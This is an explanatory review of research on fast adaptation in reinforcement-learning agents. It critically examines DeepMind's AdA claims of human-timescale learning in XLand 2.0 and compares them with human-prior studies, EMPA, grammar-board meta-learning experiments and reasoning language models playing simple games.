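To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team changed one at a time and retrained the agent. Most of these comparisons used only one training run per version. Five runs of a smaller AdA gave similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score, so the larger differences between versions are probably not due to chance.

Whether the agent adapted depended on its type of memory. It failed to adapt with a plain recurrent network, the type that learned bandits in the 2016 experiments. Adding attention over 64 stored states recovered most of the transformer's performance at the same network size. Adapting seems to require looking up particular past events, such as which two objects vanished, and a recurrent network has to compress all of them into one running summary.

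A longer memory also helped. Scores on five-trial episodes kept rising as the team extended the agent's effective memory from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. The agent can't easily use all of that memory, because some of the older information reaches it only indirectly, through later stored states.

Choosing tasks by surprise worked much better than drawing them at random, especially when the agent had many trials. A simpler filter also beat random drawing. It compared AdA with a player that did nothing, and discarded tasks that looked too easy or uninformative. Under both methods, the selected tasks became more complex during training, although neither measures complexity. A large pool of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee good training, and the order in which the agent encounters them also matters.

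Larger networks scored higher, with the largest gains at the low percentiles and with many trials. The team varied the transformer part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest network needed distillation from a teacher, and without it scored lower than a network with 23 million. Distillation also helped when teacher and student were the same size and together had as much experience as an agent trained alone. The team suspects that networks learn poor representations early in training, and that a fresh student can avoid them.

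Larger networks had less of an advantage when the team compared networks after equal computation instead of equal numbers of steps. By that measure, networks with about 57 million transformer parameters scored highest. This result may partly reflect inefficient software, because larger networks still did better when the team counted only the computation spent on updating weights.

The comparison of task pools bears most directly on the title question. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks beat agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for a network of 75 million parameters than for one of 23 million. This fits the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, in which models with small training sets memorised them and extra capacity could make the problem worse. But the larger pool had both 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games, so the experiment doesn't show whether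 the extra worlds or the extra games made the difference.

Another experiment kept the number of tasks roughly constant but removed most of the variety in the terrain. One group of agents trained on 200 million tasks, made by combining 50,000 games with 4,000 worlds. The other trained on 250 million tasks, made by combining 50,000 games with 5,000 arrangements of objects in a single empty room. The team then tested each group on new tasks of the kind it had trained on. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones. In the varied worlds, scores kept rising with network size up to 75 million parameters, the largest size tested.

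The result suggests that a larger network needs more varied tasks to benefit from its size, and that the number of tasks is a poor measure of variety. But the two groups also had different teachers. The empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations that began in XLand 1.0. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the terrain.

### What 10^40 tasks amount to

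Bauer and colleagues describe XLand 2.0 as a space of more than 10^40 possible tasks. They list what goes into this estimate but don't show the multiplication. The table shows one way to do it, counting goals, rules and starting objects but not maps.

| Ingredient | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Kinds of object (4 shapes × 3 colours) | 12 |
| Condition of a rule (7 predicates × 12 objects × 12 objects) | 1,008 |
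| Result of a rule (up to 3 objects, ignoring order) | 455 |
| One complete rule, with 7 options for hiding (1,008 × 455 × 7) | 3.2 million |
| Five rules, ignoring order | 2.8 × 10^30 |
| Goal (same form as a condition) | 1,008 |
| Up to 20 starting objects of any kind | 226 million |
| All combinations | about 6 × 10^41 |

A predicate is a relation that can be true or false, such as "touching" or "near". The total is consistent with the team's lower bound, although it includes many combinations that no player could solve.

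Nearly all of this number comes from combining the same short list of parts in different ways. Each extra rule has 3.2 million options, and five rules account for 30 of the 41 zeros. Removing one of the three colours would make the total about 1.5 million times smaller, yet a player would hardly notice less variety. The total is too large for AdA to have memorised every possible task, but it doesn't measure how different the tasks are.

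The test games were "held-out" only in the sense that the team's check rejected exact repeats of training games. With so many possible combinations, a near copy could easily pass. Swapping the three colours throughout a game gives up to five other versions, each of which counts as new. Stooke and colleagues expected the colour of objects to have a negligible effect on difficulty. AdA may therefore have practised an equivalent of a test game in other colours, even if that exact combination is new.

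AdA still has to adapt to such a game, because its training doesn't reveal which objects in this game make the cube. But it has trained in a world where objects react in pairs or when a player does something to them, where some reactions are dead ends, and where many objects are useless. In the terms of the previous section, it has a good prior for XLand tasks. The 1,000-task test shows that AdA can use this prior to learn the details of a new task quickly, but it can't show how AdA would do if the prior were wrong.

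A few hand-written tasks come closer to testing that. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the solution is to push them with a third object. Bauer and colleagues say that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA failed the task. It still failed after a first trial in which a person solved the task and AdA received the observations as if it were playing. Such demonstrations helped on some simpler tasks. For instance, after a person showed the way to an object on a plateau, AdA reached it almost optimally. AdA could copy behaviour that was already within its abilities, but it didn't learn to use a tool from a demonstration.

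### Where AdA stops adapting

AdA trained on episodes of up to six trials but kept improving until about 13. To extend this range, the team trained a smaller version on episodes of up to 24 trials and gave it an effective memory of 7,200 steps. That agent kept improving in episodes of more than half an hour. The longer training episodes contributed most, and they helped even without the extra memory. The extra memory did not help without the longer episodes, because an agent trained only on short episodes has never learned to use older information.

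AdA's first-trial score is more puzzling, because it was almost exactly the same whether AdA had one trial or eight, even though its input included the number of trials. A player with eight trials can use the first to experiment, which should lower its first score. The agent that Wang's team trained on bandits did something like this when it gave up reward on its first pull to find out which lever was best.

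The first of Bauer and colleagues' two explanations is that AdA may already be playing optimally. In Wrong Pair Disappears, bringing two objects together is the best way to learn the rules and also the only way to make the cube, so even a perfect player might start the same way whether it had one trial or eight. If most XLand tasks are like this, equal scores don't indicate a defect.

The other explanation is that training discouraged patience. The test counts only the last trial, but training rewarded AdA in every trial and discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A reward delayed by 300 steps, the length of a full trial, counted for about 5% as much as an immediate one (0.99^300). After 75 steps, the length of the shortest trial, it counted for 47% as much. AdA therefore had little reason to sacrifice reward in one trial for information it would use several trials later. Tasks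 in which the best experiment earns nothing by itself, like the informative lever in the bandit, could distinguish the two explanations.

### An open version with less encouraging results

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers cannot repeat the AdA experiments. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built a free alternative, *XLand-MiniGrid*, which keeps the system of goals and rules but replaces the 3D world with a flat grid. The agent moves between squares, picks up one object at a time and puts it down next to others. Because the environment is simpler, training can process almost a million steps per second on one graphics processor.

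The generator works much like AdA's, but its tasks can have up to 18 rules, and its objects come in seven types and ten colours. The researchers published several sets of one million or three million tasks, ranging from those with only a goal to those with long chains of rules.

These tasks demand more adaptation than AdA's in two respects. The agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, so it has to infer what to do from its rewards. Every reset also moves the objects to new random positions, so an agent in XLand-MiniGrid can't improve just by remembering where things are, as it can in XLand 2.0.

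Nikulin and colleagues trained agents with the RL² method and tested them on 4,096 tasks, with 25 trials per task. The scores were far from the optimum, and the 20th percentile was especially low. They extended training to a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA had, on one of the sets with the most complex tasks, but the agents still did poorly.

This result shows that a million different games and an enormous amount of practice aren't enough to produce a good learner. It doesn't contradict the AdA results, because these agents used a much simpler method with a plain recurrent memory, which had also failed in XLand 2.0. The AdA ablations support this, since that agent needed a suitable memory and careful task selection to benefit from its huge pool.

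The researchers also ran a stricter test of generalisation. They removed some types of goal from training and tested the agents on tasks with those goals, whereas AdA's test goals used only familiar relations. The XLand-MiniGrid agents did much worse on the missing types of goal than on those they had practised. The gap was large on every set of tasks, including the simplest, where the agent has no rules to discover and only needs to find out what earns reward.

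## AdA and human players on the same 30 tasks

The 1,000-task test shows that AdA improves with practice, but not whether people would improve faster. To find out, DeepMind had human players attempt its 30 hand-written single-player probe tasks and compared their results with AdA's.

### How people took the test

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes 100 paid players whom DeepMind recruited through an internal crowdsourcing pool. Each player first completed 23 practice tasks of increasing difficulty, which taught the mouse and keyboard controls, the on-screen display and how XLand works. The players therefore already knew the game when they first saw the probe tasks.

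People, unlike AdA, remember what they learned in an earlier episode, so each player attempted each task at only one trial count (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). Each player's count varied from task to task.

With 100 players and 30 tasks, the study had 3,000 episodes, or 20 for each combination of task and trial count. Technical problems, such as dropped internet connections, prevented players from finishing 3.4% of the episodes. That left an average of 19.3 results per combination, with at least 17 for each. A player who received the five trial counts equally often would have played 114 trials across the 30 tasks, taking between 19 and 76 minutes.

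The team gave each player different numbers of trials across the 30 tasks, which matches how it tested AdA. Giving everyone eight trials and plotting the score trial by trial would have been simpler, but a player with eight trials can spend the first one experimenting, so that score isn't comparable with the score of someone who has only one chance. Each human curve joins results from different people, but because every player had a variety of trial counts, an unusually good player should not raise just one end of the overall curve.

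People also carry knowledge from one task to the next. The team gave each player a different task order and kept similar tasks apart, which spread the benefit of earlier practice across the tasks but didn't remove it. On average, a player had attempted 14 or 15 other probe tasks before reaching a given one, whereas AdA began every episode with an empty memory.

### What the tasks demand

Bauer and colleagues chose situations that people find intuitive and that call for different kinds of behaviour. Five of the tasks have no rules to discover and test only navigation and memory. Most of the others take place in complicated worlds where the player sees none of the rules. These examples show the range:

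| Task | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Crafting Pyramid | Combine eight objects into four, then two, then one, using a chain of seven rules |
| Push, Don't Lift | Push cubes with the body, because lifting destroys them |
| Don't Peek | Look only at the sky, because looking at an object destroys it and ends the reward |
| Object Permanence | Remember which path leads to a cube that was visible at the start |
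| Small Workstation | Combine eight objects on a tall plateau without knocking any off the edge |
| 3 Spheres Jumbled | Find out which of three spheres creates the goal object, with time to reach only one per trial |

The 30 tasks amount to fewer than 30 independent tests, because 20 of them belong to groups of close variants (eight pairs and the four Same Signature tasks). A strength or weakness that affects results on one variant will often affect results on the others in its group.

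Some tasks also limit how fast anyone can learn. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, a newcomer has a one-in-three chance of picking the right sphere in the first trial. In the second, a player that remembers the first either repeats a success or chooses between the two remaining spheres, so its chance is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. By the third trial it is certain to know the answer. A person and an agent that both remember their choices will improve at the same rate, apart from luck and differences in how well they move. Two Doors works the same way, with the goal object behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world. Equal results on these tasks are evidence of memory, but the tasks can't distinguish between good learners by speed.

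### Where AdA and people differed

AdA's median score and the human median both rose with more trials, and both AdA and the human players improved on most individual tasks. Bauer and colleagues judged that AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human scores, especially over the first few trials.

A median over 30 tasks lies midway between the 15th and 16th scores, so a player could fail 14 tasks completely without lowering it. The results for individual tasks therefore reveal more about AdA's weaknesses. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, in which the player pushes two objects together using a third.

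AdA solved the version of Small Workstation that displays all the rules, but people did not. The player has to trigger five rules, some of them more than once, while standing among objects that easily fall off the plateau. Bauer and colleagues think people failed because the task requires precise control. The study design supports this explanation, because players could read the rules for as long as they liked before each trial. They therefore had little to discover, but still could not carry out the solution in time.

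AdA's advantage in this task probably came more from handling objects well than from adapting. Spacer Tool is a better test of adaptation because players have to work out an unfamiliar method. But a low score there could mean either that AdA didn't think of using a tool or that it lacked the skill to push with one.

### From "both improve" to "as quickly"

Bauer and colleagues describe their result in several ways. In the text, they infer "human-timescale adaptation" from the fact that both AdA and people improved with more trials. In the abstract, they write that AdA adapts "as quickly as humans". In a figure caption in the later conference version, they describe AdA's timescale as "at least as short" as the human one.

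AdA and the human players both improved, but that supports only a loose sense of "human timescale", since a player whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.15 over eight trials would also have improved. The loose sense still matters because eight trials take at most about five minutes, while learning by changing weights usually takes far longer. The fine-tuned copy of AdA needed up to half a billion steps to master its set of test tasks, or about two years of play at AdA's 7.5 steps per second. In the press, The Decoder's *Deepmind Ada brings foundation models to reinforcement learning* used a similarly loose standard. It called the process "human-level, according to Deepmind" because it takes only a few minutes, and did not examine the human study.

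Equal speed is a stronger claim, and the slope of a curve is not enough to establish it. Suppose an agent and a group of people obtain these invented median scores, measured against the fine-tuned copy as before:

| Trials allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| People | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Either one, divided by its own best score | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

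With a second trial, the agent's score rises by 0.16 and the human score by 0.08, so the agent's slope is twice as steep. But both have made 40% of their total improvement by the second trial, and the two curves coincide when each is divided by its own highest score.

Bauer and colleagues published both kinds of plot in their January 2023 preprint. They divided each side's scores by its best score to allow for systematic differences between AdA and people, in particular the lag that some players reported. This would remove the handicap exactly if lag halved every human score, but it would hide a real difference in ability if people scored half as much because they understood the tasks less well. In either case, the rescaled curves show when each side improved but not how well it played.

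Even as a measure of timing, the division is flawed. Suppose an agent's score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and people's scores rise from 0.10 to 0.30, with equal gains at each trial. After division, the agent starts at 0.75 and people start at 0.33, so the agent's curve stays higher until both reach 1, although neither learned faster.

For the conference version, the team also subtracted each side's lowest score. If the division comes after the subtraction, both curves run from 0 to 1, and the side that made a larger share of its improvement early has the higher curve. AdA's curve lies above the human one, which is the best evidence in the study that AdA adapts as quickly as people. But on this plot, a player who improves from 0.50 to 0.52 covers the same range as one who improves from 0.10 to 0.80. The plot also treats the best human score within eight trials as the end of human learning, which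 makes people look faster than they were if they would have kept improving.

The original scale has a different weakness, because it divides human reward by the reward of the fine-tuned copy, which failed Spacer Tool. On that task, the divisor is zero or close to it. Using the median keeps this one extreme score from dominating, but it also hides how far ahead people were.

Bauer and colleagues report no statistical test of whether AdA and people improved at the same speed, and their measurements suggest that chance could matter on individual tasks. AdA's score on the same task varied between episodes with a standard deviation of up to 0.43, so the team averaged 50 episodes, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.06 or less. If human scores vary as much, an average over 19 players has a standard deviation of up to 0.43 / √19 = 0.10. The improvement from one trial to eight is the difference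 between two such averages, so its standard deviation could be as high as about 0.14, and a human gain of 0.2 on one task could be largely luck.

The median over all 30 tasks should be steadier, but even a close match between the two median curves doesn't prove that AdA and the human players adapt equally fast. A suitable test would set a margin in advance, such as one trial, and check whether the data rule out a larger gap, allowing for variation among players and among tasks. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a noisy study can easily miss a real difference.

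### Which side the conditions helped

AdA and the human players saw the same world from the same viewpoint, with the same time limits, but other conditions differed:

| Condition | People | AdA | Probably helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Network play with occasional lag | No lag | AdA |
| Time to think | Unlimited before each trial | Only during play | People |
| Image | 800 × 600 pixels | 96 × 72 pixels | People |
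| Controls | Mouse and keyboard, with 23 practice tasks | Direct commands, with 100 billion training steps | AdA |
| Memory of other probe tasks | Kept | Cleared | People |
| Choice of tasks | Intuitive to people | Some very unlike its training | People |
| Choice of training settings | Does not apply | Based partly on scores on these tasks | AdA |

Human players experienced lag because the crowdsourcing pool's technical requirements ruled out running the game on their own computers. The team placed its servers close to the players but could not control the quality of every connection. Lag may have affected how fast people learned as well as their final scores. A player who has time to test only one combination per trial instead of two needs more trials to find the right one, and rescaling the scores cannot correct for that.

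Unlimited reading time favoured people, because they could also use it to think about what had gone wrong in the previous attempt, while AdA had no such pause. People also saw about 69 times as many pixels as AdA, which should have made distant objects easier to recognise.

The controls probably favoured AdA more than the table suggests. Besides the image, AdA receives numerical readings of how far away a held object is and how much force it is applying, both of which people have to judge by eye. This would matter most in tasks like Small Workstation, and less in Two Doors, where the main problem is remembering which door the player has tried.

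The 30 probe tasks were absent from AdA's training, but Bauer and colleagues used scores on them to choose the training settings for their best agent. They ranked one agent above another only if its median probe score was at least as good for every number of trials and better for some. Because this favoured settings that suited these 30 tasks, AdA may have scored better on them than it would on 30 new ones.

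This bias is probably modest, because a few training settings can't store the solution to a task, and the team says it tuned the network's design only minimally. But the team ranked the settings directly on the same kind of median curve that it later compared with the human results. Testing on new probe tasks, written after the settings were final, would have removed the doubt.

These biases work in opposite directions, but nobody has measured them, so we can't assume they cancel out. The data still support the claim that, on a typical task in this set, AdA benefited from repeated attempts about as early as people who had practised the game, within a few trials and a few minutes of play. The abstract's claim about "open-ended novel embodied 3D problems" goes further than the data do, because the study covered only 30 tasks made from XLand's own parts, including some that people could solve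 and AdA could not.

### Showing AdA the solution

The human demonstration of Spacer Tool described earlier was part of a larger set of experiments. In most of them, a fine-tuned agent played the first trial and AdA then took over. Researchers call this prompting, by analogy with giving a language model an example to continue from. AdA never saw an expert play during training.

Across all 30 tasks, prompted AdA had a higher median score than unprompted AdA at every trial count, although it could not fully match the demonstration. The benefit depended on how much AdA had to remember. In the colour-matching task, prompted AdA triggered the right rule immediately. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. An exception was Irreversible Production, which needs three rules but has the objects for the last one close together.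 Prompted AdA played it optimally.

Demonstrations did not help in Find the Cube, where the route is long and winding. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the full demonstration did not fit in AdA's memory. AdA keeps direct records of only the last 300 steps, the length of one 40-second trial. On a task of that length, it would lose direct access to the start of the demonstration as soon as it began its own attempt.

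In Small Workstation, the difficulty was physical. AdA knocked objects out of place and ended up in situations the demonstration had not covered. In Antimatter, the player has to keep black and yellow spheres out of each other's line of sight, either by destroying them in pairs or by blocking the view. After seeing a demonstration, AdA copied the destruction of pairs, but the team did not see it immediately hide the remaining spheres from each other.

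The team also recorded expert human players on six tasks, some where the fine-tuned agent's demonstrations had worked well and others that even the fine-tuned agent could not solve. One success was the version of Object Permanence with a yellow cube. The cube is visible at the start but out of sight when the player reaches a fork and has to turn right to get it, while a black cube lies to the left. The project's web page shows AdA exploring only the left path for several trials without reward. After one human demonstration, AdA reliably went to the yellow cube in the second trial.

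AdA could evidently reach the yellow cube and use the evidence it got there, but it lacked a reason to try the other path. Bauer and colleagues suggest that training had given it a preference for black cubes or for objects on its left. The bandit player with the wrong prior got stuck in the same way. AdA clearly adapted slowly to a very simple problem, which the rising median curve does not show.

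A human demonstration did not help AdA with Transform to Transport, just as it did not help with Spacer Tool. In Transform to Transport, the player has to turn a fragile object into one it can carry, move it, and then change it back. Bauer and colleagues conclude that these tasks may be too far from anything in AdA's training. The human players in the main study received no demonstrations of the probe tasks, so the results can't show whether people would have learned more from watching than AdA did.

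## Experiments that give people and agents matched tasks

AdA may have missed the yellow cube because of a preference it picked up in training. People also bring expectations to a new task, and psychologists can find out which ones matter by changing the task. If hiding some information slows people but not an agent, only the people were relying on it. Experiments like this can show whether two players with equal scores learn in the same way, which the comparison between AdA and people could not.

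### What people know before they start

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues measured how fast people learn four Atari games. They recruited 127 people online, gave each one an unfamiliar game, and told them only which keys they could use. In every game, people beat random play within a minute. In three of the four, they reached the score of a professional games tester within 15 minutes.

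The comparison agent, a deep RL program called DDQN, learned each game from scratch. After 115 hours of play, it scored less than people did after a few minutes. The team had chosen two games on which DDQN eventually overtakes people and two on which it stays behind them even after 920 hours. The human curves show each player's best score so far, so one lucky game can raise a curve permanently, but luck can't explain a gap this large.

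The team then changed what people knew before playing Frostbite, a game about jumping between ice floes. One group saw blurred animals, so players could see an object but couldn't tell it was a bird, for example. Another group read the game's manual, and a third watched a competent player for a minute and a half. The average score in the first game was 356 under normal conditions, 417 with blurring, 1,144 after the video and 1,848 after the manual.

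Tsividis's team inferred that people do well because they quickly learn how a game works, and that recognising objects such as birds adds little. But the blurring left the water, ice floes and igloos recognisable. The average scores were also uncertain by about 200 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) hid more from players and found large effects. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They made several versions of it with the same layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 new players for each, none of whom were told the goal in advance.

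| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hide surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
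| Plain blocks replace objects, and decoy blocks surround them | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, increased the time to about 3 minutes. In the version without visual cues, so many players quit that the team raised the pay. The people who quit would probably have taken the longest, so the true slowdown may be greater than the table shows.

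Knowing what keys and doors are for saves players time. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did when both looked like plain blocks. Two broader expectations mattered even more: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that similar-looking things behave alike. Infants show signs of both within their first few months. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 assume that players bring such basic knowledge to the game.

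Hiding what the objects were more than doubled the time players took in this game but made no clear difference in Frostbite, perhaps because recognising the objects is less helpful there. A player who sees a key and a door can guess most of the plan, but one who recognises a bird in Frostbite has no reason to expect it to push their character around.

Redrawing a game could also make it harder for any player to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested an RL agent that had no prior knowledge. The agent couldn't solve the full game, so they used a smaller one, which took it about 4 million actions. Hiding the objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, so visual difficulty was probably not what slowed people down. But removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions the agent needed. The team attributes this to the agent's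 network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the picture and so has a built-in assumption that similar-looking things are alike.

People finished that smaller game in about 3,000 actions with the ordinary pictures and 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were and which surfaces were usable. Even without those cues, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent, so the two cues account for only a small part of the human advantage on that game.

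Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. Like the bandit player with the wrong prior, they had no reason to explore, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much as they did.

### Building human expectations into a machine

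If people learn fast because of their expectations, a machine with similar expectations should also learn fast. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) with a program called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. The games were 27 basic designs plus variants with different objects, rules or goals, and each game had four to six levels. Each person played six games, which gave 20 players per game. All objects appeared as plain coloured squares, with the colours shuffled between players, so players couldn't recognise an object, such as a key, by its appearance.

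EMPA did not train on other games. Its designers gave it a language for describing games, in which objects of one class behave alike, rules take effect when two objects touch, and a game ends when the last object of some class disappears. While playing, EMPA searches for the description that best explains what it has observed. If it has never observed contact between two classes of objects, it tries to make objects from those classes touch. It plans by simulating moves under its current description, and plans again if something important turns out differently from the simulation.

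With ten classes of object, this language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games. EMPA can still learn quickly because it can learn about each pair of classes separately, without having to tell all these games apart one by one. A single contact between two objects reveals most of what it needs to know about how their classes interact.

The team scored players on this measure:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

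Someone who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. Someone who completes only four of the five in 1,000 steps scores 0.8 × 4/1,000 = 0.0032, about a third as much.

EMPA was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the games and less efficient on a third. On 79 of the 90 games, its score was between a tenth and ten times the human score, a range wide enough to include a player who takes nine times as many steps as people to complete every level. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as fast as the median person, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to complete two.

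EMPA also explored similarly to people. Both went directly to objects they had not yet touched and learned to avoid deadly objects after a few contacts, whereas DDQN typically needed hundreds or thousands. When the team replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with occasional random moves, EMPA failed many games completely. Unlike people, who seemed to expect only one way to win, EMPA sometimes kept looking for others after finding one.

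However, EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture, and it was told from the start which object it controlled and which ones were walls. It searched for rules in the language the designers had used to write the games, so its prior suited these games almost as well as the ideal observer's suited Alchemy. It could also spend up to 24 hours computing its moves in each game, whereas the games kept running while people thought. The results show that assumptions about objects, contact and goals are enough to produce roughly human speed in games that satisfy them. But researchers built these assumptions into EMPA, so the study can't show whether an agent would acquire them by training on many tasks.

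### Boards with and without a rule

An agent can score well on held-out tasks without having learned the rule behind them. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to test whether an agent has learned the rule. The player sees a 7 × 7 grid with one red tile showing. Clicking any other tile reveals it as red or blue, and the aim is to find every red tile while uncovering as few blue ones as possible.

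A small set of rules, or grammar, generates the boards. The program starts from one red tile and then extends a straight chain, grows a tree that branches at right angles, or adds loops of red tiles. After each step, it stops with probability one half. A player who recognises a chain after two or three tiles can find the rest without a mistake.

The team also wanted boards with the same statistical patterns but no such rule, and made them as follows:

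1. They hid one tile at a time on the grammar boards and trained a network to predict its colour from the other 48. The network was right about 99% of the time.
2. They started a new board by colouring all 49 tiles at random.
3. They hid one tile, used the network to estimate its chance of being red, and recoloured it accordingly. If the estimate was 70%, the tile became red with a probability of 0.7.
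4. They did this for every tile in random order, and repeated the whole round 20 times.

Each tile on the finished board fits the others reasonably well, but the board as a whole may not be a chain, tree or loop. The two sets did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue, or in how often pairs and triples of adjacent tiles shared a colour.

Kumar's team trained meta-RL agents with recurrent networks on a million episodes, some agents on the grammar boards and others on the matched boards. They tested each agent on held-out boards of the type it had trained on. For each type, they also recruited 25 people, who played 24 boards without any training.

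People did better on the grammar boards than on the matched boards, while the agents did the opposite. People beat the first agent on both types. The team then built a second agent with a convolutional layer, which helps a network use relationships between nearby tiles. It beat people on the matched boards but still lost to them on the grammar boards, so its poor result there can't mean that it was simply a worse learner than people.

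People also played as if they were looking for a rule. They found red tiles more reliably in the second half of a grammar board, once they had seen enough to identify the shape, but the agents did not. Some of the matched boards fit the grammar by chance. People did better on those than on the other matched boards, but the agents showed no significant difference.

As in Alchemy, training did not produce the best possible player. There was some theoretical reason to expect the agents to learn the grammar, because the best possible player for these boards would use it, but they did not. If they had been tested only on the grammar boards, they would have looked moderately successful, and a researcher might have concluded that they had learned about chains and loops.

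Another possible explanation is that the agents' advantage on the matched boards comes partly from how the team made those boards. They contain whatever errors the network made, especially on random boards unlike any it had trained on, and these errors may follow patterns that other neural networks learn easily. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this possibility in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, which reports a larger version of the experiment. This explanation would not account for why people did better than the agents on the grammar boards.

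The 2023 experiment used eight rules, including symmetry, rectangles and zigzags, and four types of network, one of them a transformer. Overall, people again did better on boards that followed a rule, and all four types of network did better on the matched boards. But people did no better with symmetry than without it, and the recurrent agent did better on rectangles and crosses than on their matched versions. The contrast therefore depends on the rule, and ordinary meta-RL can learn some rules. In some cases, agents trained only on rule-based boards did better on matched boards they had never seen than on new boards made with the rule they had trained on.

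These agents were small and trained from scratch on one type of puzzle. The recurrent agent had only 120 memory units, while AdA had a far larger network and trained on a far wider range of tasks. The results can't show that AdA relied on statistical patterns instead of rules, only that a good score on held-out tasks is compatible with either. AdA's developers could have tested which it relied on by using XLand tasks with similar statistics but no consistent rules.

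### Training agents towards the human pattern

In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, the same group (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) found a way to change which boards are easier for an agent. They first collected boards that reflect people's expectations by showing someone a 4 × 4 board with one tile hidden and asking which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next person saw the updated board with a different tile hidden. After many such steps, the boards show what people consider a simple pattern. The team again used a network to make matched boards for comparison.

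People did better on the human-made boards, while an ordinary meta-RL agent did better on the matched boards, even though it had trained only on human-made ones.

The team then trained the agent to play while also predicting a list of numbers that represented a written description of the whole board. In one version, people wrote the descriptions, often using concepts such as lines, shapes or letters. In another, a program listed the row and column of every red tile. Both kinds of description contained enough information to identify the board, at least when the human description was accurate.

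With human descriptions, the agent improved on human-made boards and became worse on matched boards, so it now showed the human pattern. With the tile lists, it improved on both but still did better on the matched ones. The benefit of human language therefore didn't come just from more information about the board during training.

The team found a similar contrast with computer programs that draw the boards. Some programs used only basic commands, such as moving and turning a pen. Others could also use a library of reusable routines, such as one that draws a U shape, which software had built from earlier drawings. Having the agent predict programs that used the library produced the human pattern. When it predicted basic programs instead, the difference between the two kinds of board was not significant. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when the library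 was available, which suggests that the library's routines compress the patterns in ways similar to people's descriptions.

As in Alchemy, the network learned something from predicting hidden facts about the task that it had not learned from reward alone. But the agent did worse on the matched boards, which shows that human-like expectations are not better in general. They help on tasks that people find natural and can hurt on others, as they did in the game with the princess.

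### Repeating the comparison with current models

General-purpose models have trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they may already share many human expectations. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models (language models that write out their thoughts before answering) from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models played the same kind of colour-coded games as EMPA did, and the paper compared them with 32 people who had learned the games in a brain scanner.

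At each step, a model received a text description of the coloured objects and their positions. Its earlier observations, actions and reasoning stayed in the conversation, and its weights did not change. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 began without knowing which object it controlled. It chose "up", saw that the dark blue object had moved up, and concluded that it controlled that object. After winning the level, it inferred that the goal was probably to carry the orange object to the green one.

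The team counted how many steps each player needed for its first win on a level. The models' distribution of step counts was close to the human one, so by this measure they learned about as fast as people. Seven of the eight models were closer to the human distribution than EMPA was. DDQN and a newer deep RL agent, EfficientZero, were far slower.

The measure favors the models, though, because it leaves out levels that a player never wins. People solved 75% of levels and the models solved between 11% and 65%, so a model that won only the easier levels could appear as fast as people. Even so, the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved slightly more levels than EMPA (65% versus 64%) and, unlike EMPA, did not have the language of the games built in.

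People and models also differed after their first win, which a score for that win alone would not show. On later wins at the same level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models between 45 and 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including detours, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their reasoning. This tendency was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in DeepSeek's.

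People and models played under different conditions. People had 60 seconds per level and then moved on whether they had won or not, while a model had to win twice in a row to advance. The team cut the human records to imitate the models' rule, but couldn't recreate what people would have done with more time. For the main results, the models also received general hints about such games in their prompt. Nobody can tell how much text about similar games was in the models' training data.

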